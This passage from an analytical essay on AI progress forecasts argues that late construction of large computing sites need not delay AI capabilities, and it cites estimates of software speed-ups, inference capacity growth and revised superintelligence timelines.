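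Whichever reading is correct, a slip ratio measured in 2025 was a poor guide to late 2026, just as SpaceX's early Falcon record was a poor guide to its later launches. The problem is worse for AI because AI can speed up its own development. Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That would be before March 2028, Altman's date for an automated researcher, so his date may be too late.

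### Why a late building need not mean late capabilities

Computing power is only one input to AI progress. The AI Futures Project says most of its uncertainty about timing is about what a given amount of computing power will achieve, and the events of 2026 support this. Anthropic's progress sped up that year even though its main Amazon site was late, and METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record on Epoch AI's index of AI abilities, scoring above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

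The largest site has mattered less than its publicity suggests. Dean expected the leading company to finish a training run of 4 × 10²⁷ operations by February 2026, four times the size of its predecessor. The AI Futures Project's best guess, with wide uncertainty, was that nobody had yet done a run much larger than the one for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. Models still improved a great deal over that year. Companies put their growing capacity to other uses, such as smaller runs, synthetic data and serving customers.

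Newer chips can also do more useful work than their raw speed implies. Li estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× while its raw computing power grew 2.6×. The extra growth equals about seven months of expansion at the 2.6× rate, which is longer than the median delay at the gigawatt sites.

To illustrate how construction delays might affect AI abilities, suppose half of a company's progress used to come from more computing power and half from better software. If all its new capacity comes four months late, it loses half of four months' progress, or two months at the old pace. If the company now advances twice as fast, it makes up the loss in one month.

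That calculation assumes software research continues while the buildings are late. But researchers also need chips to run the experiments that test their ideas. If a chip shortage is already holding up experiments, late buildings will slow software progress too, and the company could lose the whole four months.

METR's July analysis of Anthropic's code explains that merging eight times as much code produces less than eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. In a standard economic model where researchers spent half their time coding before AI, eight times the code multiplies total output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Every model METR considered gave more than 2×, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. As AI makes researchers more productive, the main limit on research is likely to shift from people to the chips they need for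 experiments.

Dean's forecast includes this shift. He expected a leading company to spend 5% of its computing power on research experiments in 2025 and 35% by the end of 2027, while the share that served customers fell from 30% to 13%. The AI Futures Project also expects growth in training compute and staff to slow. Allowing for both slowdowns pushed its dates for the rush to superintelligence back by about six months to a year, from between late 2027 and mid-2029 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. That estimate predates METR's November assessment, which found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the speed-up over the next year.
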